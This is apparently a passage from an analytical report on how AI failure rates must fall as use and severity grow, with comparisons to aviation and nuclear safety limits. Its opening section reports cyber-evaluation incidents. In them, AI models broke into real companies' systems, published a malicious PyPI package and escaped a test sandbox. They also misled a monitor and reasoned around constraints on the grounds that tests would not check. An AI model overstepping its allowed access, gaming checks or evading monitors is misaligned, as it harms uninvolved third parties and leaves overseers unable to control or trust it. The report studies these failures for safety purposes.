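The earliest incident, in January 2026, involved an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.6. It accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the command failed because of another configuration error, and seven later attempts failed as well. The model then reached a third party's machine, where a password in a file gave it administrator access. It collected more passwords, changed the settings to make the system easier to get into, and read one person's personal information. It stopped when it ran out of tokens.

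In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name was almost identical to that of its fictional target, each time after failing to find the flag where it was supposed to look. The model acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded the email addresses of all the users (433 by its count), read chat histories and deleted a user's account. The attack ended when the company's server stopped responding.

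Claude Mythos 5 made the greatest effort. During its exercise it found instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, and wait for its target to install it. PyPI required an email address, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. The model tried and failed to find money for a number, but eventually found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked a security company's passwords, which the model used to get into that company's live database. Early in the run, it had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that the internet was simulated.

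An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that the internet was a sealed replica. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's system, downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. It stopped when it recognized the company as real, although Anthropic's reruns suggest its stopping was partly luck.

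The damage was modest, mostly because of circumstances rather than the models' restraint. PyPI's automatic defenses removed the malicious package within an hour. Anthropic believes the 15 systems that installed it all belonged to security firms that test new software in isolation. The database that Opus 4.7 reached held only several hundred rows. It also helped that each model worked alone, stuck to its assigned exercise and did not try to hide what it had done.

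These incidents only partly support the idea that more capable models do more harm. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), rated the Opus 4.7 break-in as the most serious in impact, yet Opus 4.7 was the oldest of the three models it covered. All three used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and the harm depended largely on what each model happened to find. The role of capability is clearer in the case of Mythos 5, which persisted for almost 1,900 actions and got past one barrier after another. A weaker agent would probably have stopped when it needed a phone number.

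Anthropic at first saw the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated. In September it withdrew that interpretation, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on.

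Biased reasoning can make a failure more severe by misleading the monitors that should catch it. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through one of its monitoring systems, which uses an AI model to look for dangerous behavior. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. The same bad argument misled both the model and the monitor, so their failures were not independent.

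More skill can help a model get past the safeguards meant to contain it, as an incident at OpenAI shows. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a zero-day, a previously unknown flaw, and had then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its own four incidents, but isolation did not contain OpenAI's models.

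Testers also can't rely on isolation when they want a model to have internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 that access during its own testing, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet.

### What a model can do to a network

AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practicing attacks. It tested the Astra models with their safeguards off, so the results help in judging severity. They show what a model can do once its safeguards have failed, but they don't measure how often that happens.

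The Last Ones range simulates a small, weakly defended company network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first scouting to complete control, and AISI estimates it would take people about 20 hours. Cooling Tower focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. Zero Energy, the hardest range, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

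| Range | Model | Results published (2026) | Successful attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | April | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
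| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

The GPT-5.5 result appears in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The May results appear in Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (ARY News, 2026).

Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. A model with a 26% chance of success would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so zero successes for Opus 4.6 does not prove that it could never take over the network. The difference between 3 and 6 successes could also be chance. The average number of steps completed is more informative, and it rose from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview. The Zero Energy results are much more certain, because twelve successes in twelve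 attempts imply, at 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the test's conditions.

How much a higher success rate matters depends on whether the attempt can be repeated. An attacker with a 30% chance of success on each of ten independent attempts will succeed at least once 97% of the time, so raising that chance to 60% adds little. The earlier rise from almost no chance to 30% mattered more. For a misaligned action that an agent attempts only once, going from 30% to 60% doubles the severity.

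The attacks have also become cheaper. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to solve AISI's Zero Energy cyber range, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. At those prices, $10,000 would pay for about 23 typical attacks with the older model and about 60 with the newer one. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. To solve it, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

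Real companies may be harder to attack than the simulated network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was defending it and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The 78% figure is therefore weak evidence about a company whose security team is watching for intruders. In April, AISI had given a similar warning about its easier ranges, where models also faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off alarms.

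Tests on real software and hardware also show a large improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

OpenAI nevertheless places both Astra models at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and AISI considers the Zero Energy results consistent with that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Irregular's results may differ from this rating partly because of different ideas of what counts as hardened.

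### Which failures have become more severe

Failures that lead to attacks on computer networks have clearly become more severe, at least for networks without active defenders. Before April 2026, no model had taken over even AISI's weakly defended network. By December, a model whose safeguards had failed could take over a much better protected one for less than $200. The increase in severity applies both when an agent attacks on its own initiative and when an attacker gets past a model's safeguards.

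For misuse, the harm from one developer's failure also depends on what other models can do. Anthropic had expected another company to take 6 to 18 months to release a model with hacking skills similar to those of Mythos Preview, but Axios reported a close rival within a month. Once several models can do the same job, a jailbreak of one adds less harm, because the attacker could have used another. Total harm may still rise, but less of it depends on any single safeguard. The same skills can help defenders, so severity could fall again if they repair weaknesses before attackers find them.

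The potential harm from misaligned actions has risen more clearly than the recorded harm. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe as the four break-ins.

Most recorded violations are minor. Anthropic found that in the last part of Mythos 5's training, the model reasoned its way around a constraint in about 2% of episodes. Its most common justification, in 42% of the flagged episodes, was that the tests wouldn't check for a violation. Only 0.5% involved dismissing the situation as unreal, which is how the model justified its attack through PyPI.

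But the average harm per violation can rise a lot even if most violations stay minor. Suppose 999 violations in 1,000 do one unit of harm each and the remaining one does 1,000 units. The average is about 2. If greater capability makes the serious violation ten times worse and changes nothing else, the average rises to about 11, but an operator who looked at a typical violation would see no difference.

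Permissions and defenses can also limit the severity of failures as models become more capable. Mythos 5 could not have published anything from a sealed test environment, or without getting around the email requirement. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A more capable model may also be better at noticing that something has gone wrong and stopping, as the research model eventually did. A developer therefore can't judge how severe a failure will be from a capability score alone, because severity also depends on the model's access, such as whether it is in a sealed environment or has a company's passwords.

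There is no comparable evidence for ordinary mistakes. A wrong date from GPT-6.2 Astra is no worse in itself than the same one from a 2023 chatbot. It might do more harm if people check stronger models less, but neither AISI's tests nor Anthropic's incident reports measure whether they do. If readers used to catch half the errors and now catch a tenth, the share that gets through rises from 50% to 90%, and severity rises by a factor of 1.8. Even if they stopped checking altogether, severity would only double. It can rise much more where people used to catch almost every error. If a hospital's reviewers once caught 99% of a system's errors, then came to trust it and caught only half, fifty times as many would get through.

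## How much lower must the failure rate be for the next model generation?

The effects of growing use and rising severity multiply. If use grows by a factor of g and the average harm per failure by a factor of s, keeping expected harm constant requires

new required failure rate = old required failure rate / (g × s)

Suppose each model generation brings 1.5 times the use and three times the harm per failure. The first figure is close to last year's growth in ChatGPT's weekly users, and the second is purely illustrative. The required failure rate then falls by a factor of 4.5 per generation. A system that could previously fail once in 100,000 uses may fail only once in 450,000 after one generation and once in 9.1 million after three, which requires nearly two more nines of reliability.

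Most of that comes from the severity factor, which nobody measures well. The table holds growth in use at 1.5 times per generation and varies the growth in severity.

| Growth in severity per generation | Required cut per generation | Required cut after three generations | Nines to gain after three generations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 times | None (the rate may rise by a third) | None (the rate may rise 2.4 times) | −0.37 |
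| 1 (no change) | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 0.53 |
| 1.5 times | 2.25 times | 11 times | 1.06 |
| 3 times | 4.5 times | 91 times | 1.96 |
| 10 times | 15 times | 3,375 times | 3.53 |

If one person assumes that severity is constant and another that it rises tenfold per generation, their estimates of the required failure rate will differ by a factor of 1,000 after three generations. Errors about use matter much less. If an operator expects use to grow by a factor of 1.3 per generation and it grows by 1.7, the requirement after three generations is off by a factor of only 2.2. Companies can also count their users, whereas the evidence of rising severity comes mostly from hacking tests and can't be converted into a growth factor.

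The pace of releases also matters, because use grows over time while severity grows with each new model. If severity triples with each generation and use grows 1.5 times a year, a developer that releases two generations a year must cut its failure rate by a factor of 13.5 every year. A developer that releases one generation every two years must cut it by a factor of 2.6 every year.

All of this assumes a fixed harm limit. An operator might argue that a service with more users brings more benefits, so the limit should rise in proportion to use. In that case g drops out, and the failure rate in the illustration must fall 27-fold over three generations instead of 91-fold.

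### One calculation for each class of failure

A single severity factor for all failures can hide most of the risk, because more capable models make some kinds of failure much worse and leave others unchanged. In the invented example below, harm is in arbitrary units and use again grows by a factor of 1.5.

| Class | Failures a year, old model | Harm per failure, old model | Harm per failure, new model | Required cut in failure rate |
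| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 times |
| Serious | 50 | 100 | 300 | 4.5 times |
| Catastrophic | 0.01 (one a century) | 1 million | 10 million | 15 times |

The old model's expected harm is 25,000 units a year. The new model's average harm per failure is five times higher, so an operator who used only the average would aim to cut the overall failure rate by a factor of 7.5. The easiest way might be to remove minor failures, because they are so numerous. The operator could hit the target by removing 87% of all failures, all of them minor, but expected harm would fall by only 7%, to about seven times the old level.

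An operator relying on its own records would probably underestimate the required cut. A catastrophe that happens once a century has a 99% chance of not appearing in any given year's incident log. Without it, the average harm per failure would appear to rise by a factor of only 1.7, and the failure rate would appear to need cutting by a factor of 2.5 rather than 7.5.

A distribution is heavy-tailed when rare, very large values make up much of the total. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a failure doing more than x units of harm is 1/√x, up to a maximum of one million units. Half of all failures do less than 4 units of harm, but the average is about 2,000, and the worst 1% of failures account for 95% of the total. This curve is not an estimate for AI, but it shows why a hundred recorded incidents may be too few to measure average severity reliably.

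### How engineers tie frequency to severity

Engineers in other fields deal with this problem by setting a separate limit for each class of severity. Rabanser and colleagues write that every safety-critical field sets target probabilities for catastrophic failures based on their consequences. *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024), a guidance document from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, gives the following limits for failures of an airliner's systems.

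| Class | Effect on passengers | Highest average probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

Each step up in severity requires a failure rate 100 times lower. In 1988 the FAA was already asking for a "logical and acceptable inverse relationship" between the probability of a failure and its severity.

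Each limit applies to one failure condition, meaning one way the aircraft's systems can fail. If an airliner had 100 catastrophic failure conditions and each just met the limit, the combined risk would be about 1 in 10 million per flight hour. An AI developer who set a limit for each kind of harmful behavior would also have to track how many kinds there were.

The numerical limits don't change as people fly more, but the FAA also defines the classes in words, and those definitions depend on the size of the fleet. A catastrophic failure condition must be so improbable that nobody expects it to occur during the operating life of all aircraft of that type. Suppose a manufacturer builds 1,000 aircraft and each flies for 60,000 hours. A failure condition with a probability of one in a billion per hour has about a 6% chance of occurring in that time. If the manufacturer builds 10,000 aircraft,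 the chance is about 45%. The design still meets the numerical limit, but it is hard to say that nobody expects the failure. The same problem arises for AI if a developer sets a failure limit per query and then gains ten times as many users.

The FAA describes its numerical probabilities as guidelines, and it generally doesn't accept a numerical analysis alone as showing that a catastrophe is improbable enough. It also requires, with narrow exceptions, that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. For complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively, the FAA accepts "development assurance", a disciplined process for finding errors in the requirements and design. The process must be more rigorous when a malfunction could do more harm. The FAA also considers it currently infeasible to assign probabilities to the mistakes of pilots and mechanics. Language models present similar difficulties,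 since no tester can try every prompt.

Frequency-consequence curves, or FN curves, avoid sorting harm into a few classes. They show how often accidents kill at least n people, for every value of n. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the general form of the limit:

yearly probability of an accident that kills n or more people ≤ C / n^α

C is the tolerated yearly probability of an accident that kills at least one person, and α determines how quickly the limit falls as accidents get bigger. If α is 1, the tolerated frequency falls tenfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold, which engineers call risk-neutral. If α is 2, it falls a hundredfold, which is risk-averse. The Dutch limit for a hazardous industrial plant has a C of 0.001 and an α of 2, so it allows an accident that kills ten or more people once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 1,000 or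 more once in a billion years.

The choice of α makes a big difference for AI. If severity triples in each generation, the risk-neutral version requires a threefold cut in the failure rate, as in the illustration above, while the risk-averse version requires a ninefold cut. With use also growing 1.5 times per generation, the risk-averse version requires a 13.5-fold cut per generation and a cut of about 2,460-fold over three generations. That adds about 3.4 nines of reliability, compared with two under the risk-neutral version.

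The usual argument for risk aversion is that the public minds 1,000 deaths in one explosion more than 1,000 deaths in separate car crashes. Large disasters can also do damage that a death count leaves out, such as overwhelming hospitals. But a safety budget that gives extra weight to preventing large accidents may save fewer lives on average than one that weights every death equally.

The FAA doesn't put a number on the harm in each class of failure, so it isn't clear whether its limits are risk-neutral or risk-averse. A hundredfold cut in the allowed failure rate is risk-neutral if a hazardous failure kills two people and a catastrophic one kills 200, but risk-averse if the catastrophic one kills 20.

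### Dividing a national limit among many sites

In the 1990s the Dutch engineers Vrijling, van Hengel and Houben proposed a rule that tightens the limit for each site as an activity spreads. The rule, which TU Delft's chapter sets out, starts with a limit for the whole country and divides it among the sites where an activity takes place. The national limit is

E + kσ ≤ 100β

E is the expected number of deaths a year from the activity, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the yearly number varies. The factor k sets the weight given to that variation, and its proposed value is 3. The factor β reflects how voluntary and beneficial the activity is, and ranges from 100 for mountain climbing to 0.01 for living near a factory.

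The σ term makes the rule stricter for large accidents. A 1 in 100 yearly chance of one death and a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 100 deaths both have an expected value of 0.01 deaths a year, but the standard deviation is about 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second. (TU Delft's chapter mistakenly prints 0.1 for both.) With k at 3, the second risk uses about ten times as much of the national limit as the first.

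The limit for each site follows in three steps:

1. Suppose there are M independent sites, each with a yearly accident probability of p, and that each accident kills n people. Then E = M × p × n, and σ is about n × √(M × p).
2. If accidents are rare, σ is much larger than E, so the national limit is approximately k × n × √(M × p) ≤ 100β.
3. Squaring both sides and solving for p gives p ≤ (100β / k)² / (M × n²).

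The permitted accident probability at each site is therefore inversely proportional to the number of sites and to the square of the number of deaths. With 1,000 sites, a k of 3 and a β of 0.03, the formula gives 0.001 / n², which is exactly the official Dutch limit for industrial plants. This match only weakly supports the official limit, because β is a matter of judgment and other values would give a different result.

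If accidents are frequent, E is much larger than kσ, and the limit becomes p ≤ 100β / (M × n). This has the same form as p = B / (N × S), with sites in place of uses. Doubling the number of sites halves the permitted probability at each, whether accidents are rare or frequent, and risk aversion changes only the effect of severity.

That result assumes the sites are independent, but companies that use the same AI model are not. If one shared fault would cause an accident at every site at once, σ is about M × n × √p, and the limit becomes p ≤ (100β / k)² / (M² × n²). With ten times as many sites, the probability must then be a hundred times lower. Real deployments probably fall between these extremes, since companies give the same model different tools and permissions.

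Dutch authorities apply the rule less strictly than the formula suggests. The official limit has a fixed C, so it doesn't fall when someone builds another plant. Officials use the limit as a reference when they judge a site's risk to the public, and they may approve a site that exceeds it if they give reasons. They must also justify accepting a risk below the limit.

The Netherlands also limits the risk to individuals. For new plants, someone who stayed at one spot near homes or schools all year must have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of being killed by an accident that year. That limit stays the same however many plants there are. An AI developer could likewise set one limit on the risk to each user, which would not change with growth, and another on total harm, which would require a lower failure rate as use grows.

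### What company policies and EU law require

AI companies also require stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, but they usually base the requirement on what a model can do rather than how many people use it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists several "capability or usage" thresholds and the precautions that the company thinks each one calls for. If a model could help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon, the developer should show that individuals and small teams would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind, even well-funded groups should be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably.

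One threshold depends partly on how people use AI. It covers systems that organizations rely on heavily and give wide access to sensitive assets, if those systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Heavy reliance and wide access can both make failures more severe, but the threshold does not account for the number of users.

At each threshold, Anthropic calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is low rather than a maximum failure rate. It says AI is developing too quickly to specify in advance which tests or precautions will be enough. The numbers in its policy measure capability. For example, one threshold is met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

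Anthropic says on its website that its regular risk reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview only in words.

Anthropic has also weakened its commitment to an absolute limit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy set out the precautions needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That concern is reasonable, but under the new policy the level of risk Anthropic accepts may depend on what its competitors do.

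OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires stricter safeguards at two levels of capability. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and a "Critical" model also needs them during development. OpenAI also reviews some changes in deployment, such as releasing a model's weights, and requires extra safeguards for large-scale internal use of models with High hacking ability. Growth in the number of users does not trigger a review or extra safeguards.

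OpenAI provides more of what a numerical limit would need than Anthropic does. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also says it will set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, though the framework's main text gives no figures. Like Anthropic, it allows for competition. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but it must first conclude that this wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must stay more protective than the rival.

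In August 2026, after one of its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company now requires continuous monitoring during reinforcement learning for all models at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, and its target is to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This target sets a numerical standard for how quickly failures are detected, but it does not limit how often they happen.

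Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and said that this required stronger safeguards. By November, OpenAI had organized its precautions by stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolated environments during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment "at scale" after release. These stages partly account for the number of users, because more safeguards apply as a model moves from researchers to the public, but that number can still grow a hundredfold after release.

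The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also ties safeguards to "critical capability levels". The company decides case by case whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The European Union's AI Act takes the number of users into account more directly. Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing that risk and reporting serious incidents. Annex XIII lists the criteria for deciding which models pose such a risk, including computing power, capability and the number of registered users. The act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Because this is a single threshold, the provider of a model with 10 million business users has the same duties as the provider of one with 10,000, and doesn't have to meet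 a lower failure rate.

Companies can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the act, and it lets them choose the numbers. Companies that sign it define their own risk tiers, mainly by capability, and their own criteria for accepting a risk. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the code and a similar California law. The framework has tiers for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and a procedure for deciding whether to accept a risk.

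Avoiding numerical standards makes sense when the harm is catastrophic. Keeping ChatGPT's yearly chance of a catastrophe to 1% would take about 14 nines of reliability. No test could confirm that, and a company might claim to meet the standard based on doubtful assumptions.

Individual safeguards are much easier to test. Testers need only a few thousand attempts to check whether a filter stops 99% of a specified set of attacks. If developers published such thresholds, outsiders could see whether, and by how much, the thresholds became stricter from one model generation to the next.

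## How did aviation and nuclear power respond to growth?

Airlines faced this problem decades before AI companies did. Traffic grew, but the fatal accident rate fell faster, so the number of fatal accidents fell too. The example from nuclear power is a calculation rather than an achieved improvement. In 2003, a group at MIT calculated how much safer reactors would have to become if the world built far more of them. Both cases illustrate why failure rates must fall as use grows, but neither industry has had to improve as fast as AI developers must.

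### Forecasts of a crash every week

By 1990, the rate of jet airliner hull losses (accidents that write off the aircraft) had stayed at about 1.5 per million flights for 15 years. In *Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate*, Boeing safety engineer Weener (1992) expected the rate to resume a slow decline, but calculated that growth in traffic could still bring five more accidents a year by 2005.

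Other forecasts were more alarming. The 1991 Los Angeles Times editorial *Are We Destined to Die in the Air?* warned of a major accident every two or three weeks by about 2005. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) cited a Boeing projection that an airliner would crash almost weekly by 2015 unless the global accident rate fell. The head of the airline association IATA told Flight International that traffic might double in 12 to 14 years, and that accidents would double too if the accident rate stayed the same.

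The forecast of weekly accidents rested on reasonable arithmetic. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports 33.1 million departures in 2025. At the old rate of 1.5 hull losses per million departures, there would have been about 50 that year, nearly one a week. There were actually six, or seven including the crash of Air India Flight 171, which Boeing leaves out until investigators determine its cause.

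These forecasters worried about the number of crashes as well as the crash rate. Weener thought the public would believe safety was getting worse if the number rose, even if each flight was becoming safer, so he wanted to hold the yearly number steady. This goal is in effect a fixed limit on total yearly harm, unlike the FAA's design limits, which are set per flight hour.

### An 80% cut in ten years

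The White House commission set a goal of cutting the US fatal accident rate by a factor of five within ten years. To meet it, the rate would have to fall about 15% a year, since 0.85 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.2. A fivefold cut is a gain of 0.7 nines.

The goal of an 80% cut in the accident rate was much stricter than growth alone required. The commission expected yearly passengers to rise from just over 500 million to more than 800 million by 2007. If flights grew in proportion, a cut of a little under 40% would have kept the number of accidents constant, and an 80% cut would have reduced it to about a third.

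It was also ambitious because the rate had barely moved for two decades. *Improving Air Safety*, a 2001 article by Oster, Strong and Zorn in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that the industry had already dealt with the most obvious causes of crashes.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a voluntary group of airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies, took on the goal. AeroSafety World (2007), an industry magazine, describes CAST's method. Analysts started with the deadliest kinds of accident, such as flying a working aircraft into a mountain. They reconstructed the chain of events in past cases, listed remedies for each problem and scored how well each would work. Another team assessed whether the remedies were affordable and practical. CAST then weighted past accidents by severity and estimated how much of the total risk each project would remove. The projects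 included pilot training, clearer operating procedures and better cockpit warnings.

*Safety seen as central to avoiding the rocky shoals of financial disaster*, a 2003 Defense Daily article, reported that 46 measures costing about $500 million would cut the rate by 73%, while reaching the 80% goal would take 84 measures and about $5 billion. The last 0.13 nines would therefore have cost nine times as much as the first 0.57. CAST's leaders judged the smaller package more cost-effective. AeroSafety World later put its cost at $540 million and the savings from fewer accidents at more than $670 million a year. AI developers may have a weaker financial incentive, because much of the harm from a failure can fall on people who are not their customers.

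As crashes became rarer, airlines learned more from flights that ended safely. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reports that US Airways found from flight-recorder data that many of its aircraft were approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, too fast and too steeply. The FAA changed the approach procedure before this caused a crash. Such warning signs are far easier to measure than accidents. Weener describes an airline that recorded 265 approaches outside its limits in 2,100 flights, or about one in eight. That is more than 80,000 times the hull-loss rate of the period, so an airline could tell within weeks whether a remedy was working.

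### How far the accident rate fell

The US effort came close to its goal, but how close depends on the metric. AeroSafety World gives a 73% reduction by 2007, which is CAST's estimate of the risk its safety measures removed, not a count of accidents. The Democrat-Gazette reported that the fatal accident rate fell about 65%, but its own figures show a drop from one fatal accident in nearly 2 million departures to one in 4.5 million, which is closer to 56%.

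The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* gives a larger figure, an 83% fall in "fatality risk" between 1998 and 2008. This measure gives deadlier accidents more weight. For example, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) treats 65 US accidents as equivalent to the loss of 13.9 full planeloads. Fatality risk can therefore fall if accidents become less deadly or less frequent.

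A longer comparison by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, shows that the fatal accident rate fell by about 80%, from 0.030 per 100,000 flight hours in 1983–2000 to 0.006 in 2001–2017. The Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020) gives both figures but labels the first as per 100,000 flights. Its other data show that this figure must also be per flight hour. It reports 569 accidents in the earlier period, at 0.251 per 100,000 flight hours, which implies about 227 million hours. The 71 fatal accidents among them work out at 0.031 per 100,000 hours. AVweb's *NTSB* also quotes the agency using flight hours for both periods.

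The later figure also seems to omit some fatal accidents. The article lists 23 for 2001–2017, which would give a rate of 0.007. Leaving out four gives 0.006, so the NTSB probably excluded the four airliners hijacked on September 11, 2001. With all 23 included, the rate fell by about 76%.

Boeing reports that the worldwide fatal accident rate fell 60% "over the past two decades". It compares the average for 2006–2015 with the average for 2016–2025, so the improvement took about ten years rather than twenty. Departures rose 22% between the two periods, so the number of fatal accidents fell by about half (0.4 × 1.22 ≈ 0.49), as Boeing also states.

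| Measure | Period | Fall | Equivalent fall per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal for the US fatal accident rate | 1997 to 2007 | 80% | 15% |
| US fatal accidents per departure | 1997 to 2007 | 56% to 65% | 8% to 10% |
| US fatality risk | 1998 to 2008 | 83% | 16% |
| US fatal accidents per flight hour | 1983–2000 to 2001–2017 | 80% | 9% |
| World fatal accidents per departure | 2006–2015 to 2016–2025 | 60% | 9% |

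It is hard to say how much of this CAST achieved. An FAA text published by the US road safety agency, NHTSA (2016), also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities. Chance also matters when crashes are so rare. GAO's *Aviation Safety*, a report to Congress in 2000, found that the government's programme addressed problems behind over three-quarters of recent fatal airline accidents. Even eliminating all of those accidents would probably have fallen short of the 80% goal.

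As a rough comparison, a former FAA executive writes in Flying's *Have FAA/Industry Safety Efforts Worked?* that a parallel effort in private flying brought no significant improvement in the fatal accident rate. The method may work best when a few large organizations control the training, equipment and data. The biggest AI developers have that kind of control over their own services, but not over models that other people download and run.

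### The MIT calculation for nuclear power

Ansolabehere, Deutch and colleagues (2003), in *The Future of Nuclear Power*, considered a scenario in which the world's nuclear capacity would nearly triple by 2050. They assumed that a reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that damaged its core. Over the 50 years from 2005, they expected 40,000 reactor-years of operation (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year), so

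40,000 × 1/10,000 = 4 core-damage accidents

The goal was one accident or fewer. An average of one would require a rate of 1 in 40,000, but the proposed rate was 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the existing rate. The extra margin is useful because lowering the average from one accident to 0.4 lowers the chance of at least one from 63% to 33%.

Growth accounts for only a factor of two in the tenfold cut. About 400 existing reactors running for 50 years would accumulate 20,000 reactor-years and have two expected accidents. The larger fleet doubles the expected accidents to four. Lowering the target from two accidents to one requires another factor of two, and the safety margin contributes the remaining factor of 2.5.

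The accident rate is the least certain input. It comes from probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers list the ways a reactor can fail, trace what would happen next and estimate how often each sequence would damage the core. US reactors had one such accident in 2,679 reactor-years, at Three Mile Island in 1979, which suggests a higher rate than the engineers estimated. At that rate the larger fleet would have 15 accidents, or 1.5 if the rate fell tenfold. But a single accident is weak evidence against the engineers' estimate. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, there would still have been a 24% chance of at least one accident over that period.

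How much safer reactors must become also depends on what counts as a failure. In their overview, Ansolabehere and colleagues set the limit at less than one serious release of radioactivity in 50 years, from reactors and all other parts of the fuel cycle. They estimate that the containment around a damaged core fails about 10% of the time. Four core-damage accidents would produce 0.4 large releases on average, so the reactors alone would meet that limit without improvement. Ansolabehere and colleagues had other reasons to count core damage as a failure, since it destroys an expensive plant and undermines public confidence even if the radiation stays inside.

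Designers claimed that new reactors could already meet the stricter rate, but confirming this through operating experience would take about 300,000 reactor-years without an accident, or 750 years with 400 reactors. Reactors can also fail together, as in March 2011, when a single tsunami led to core damage in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan.

### What carries over to AI

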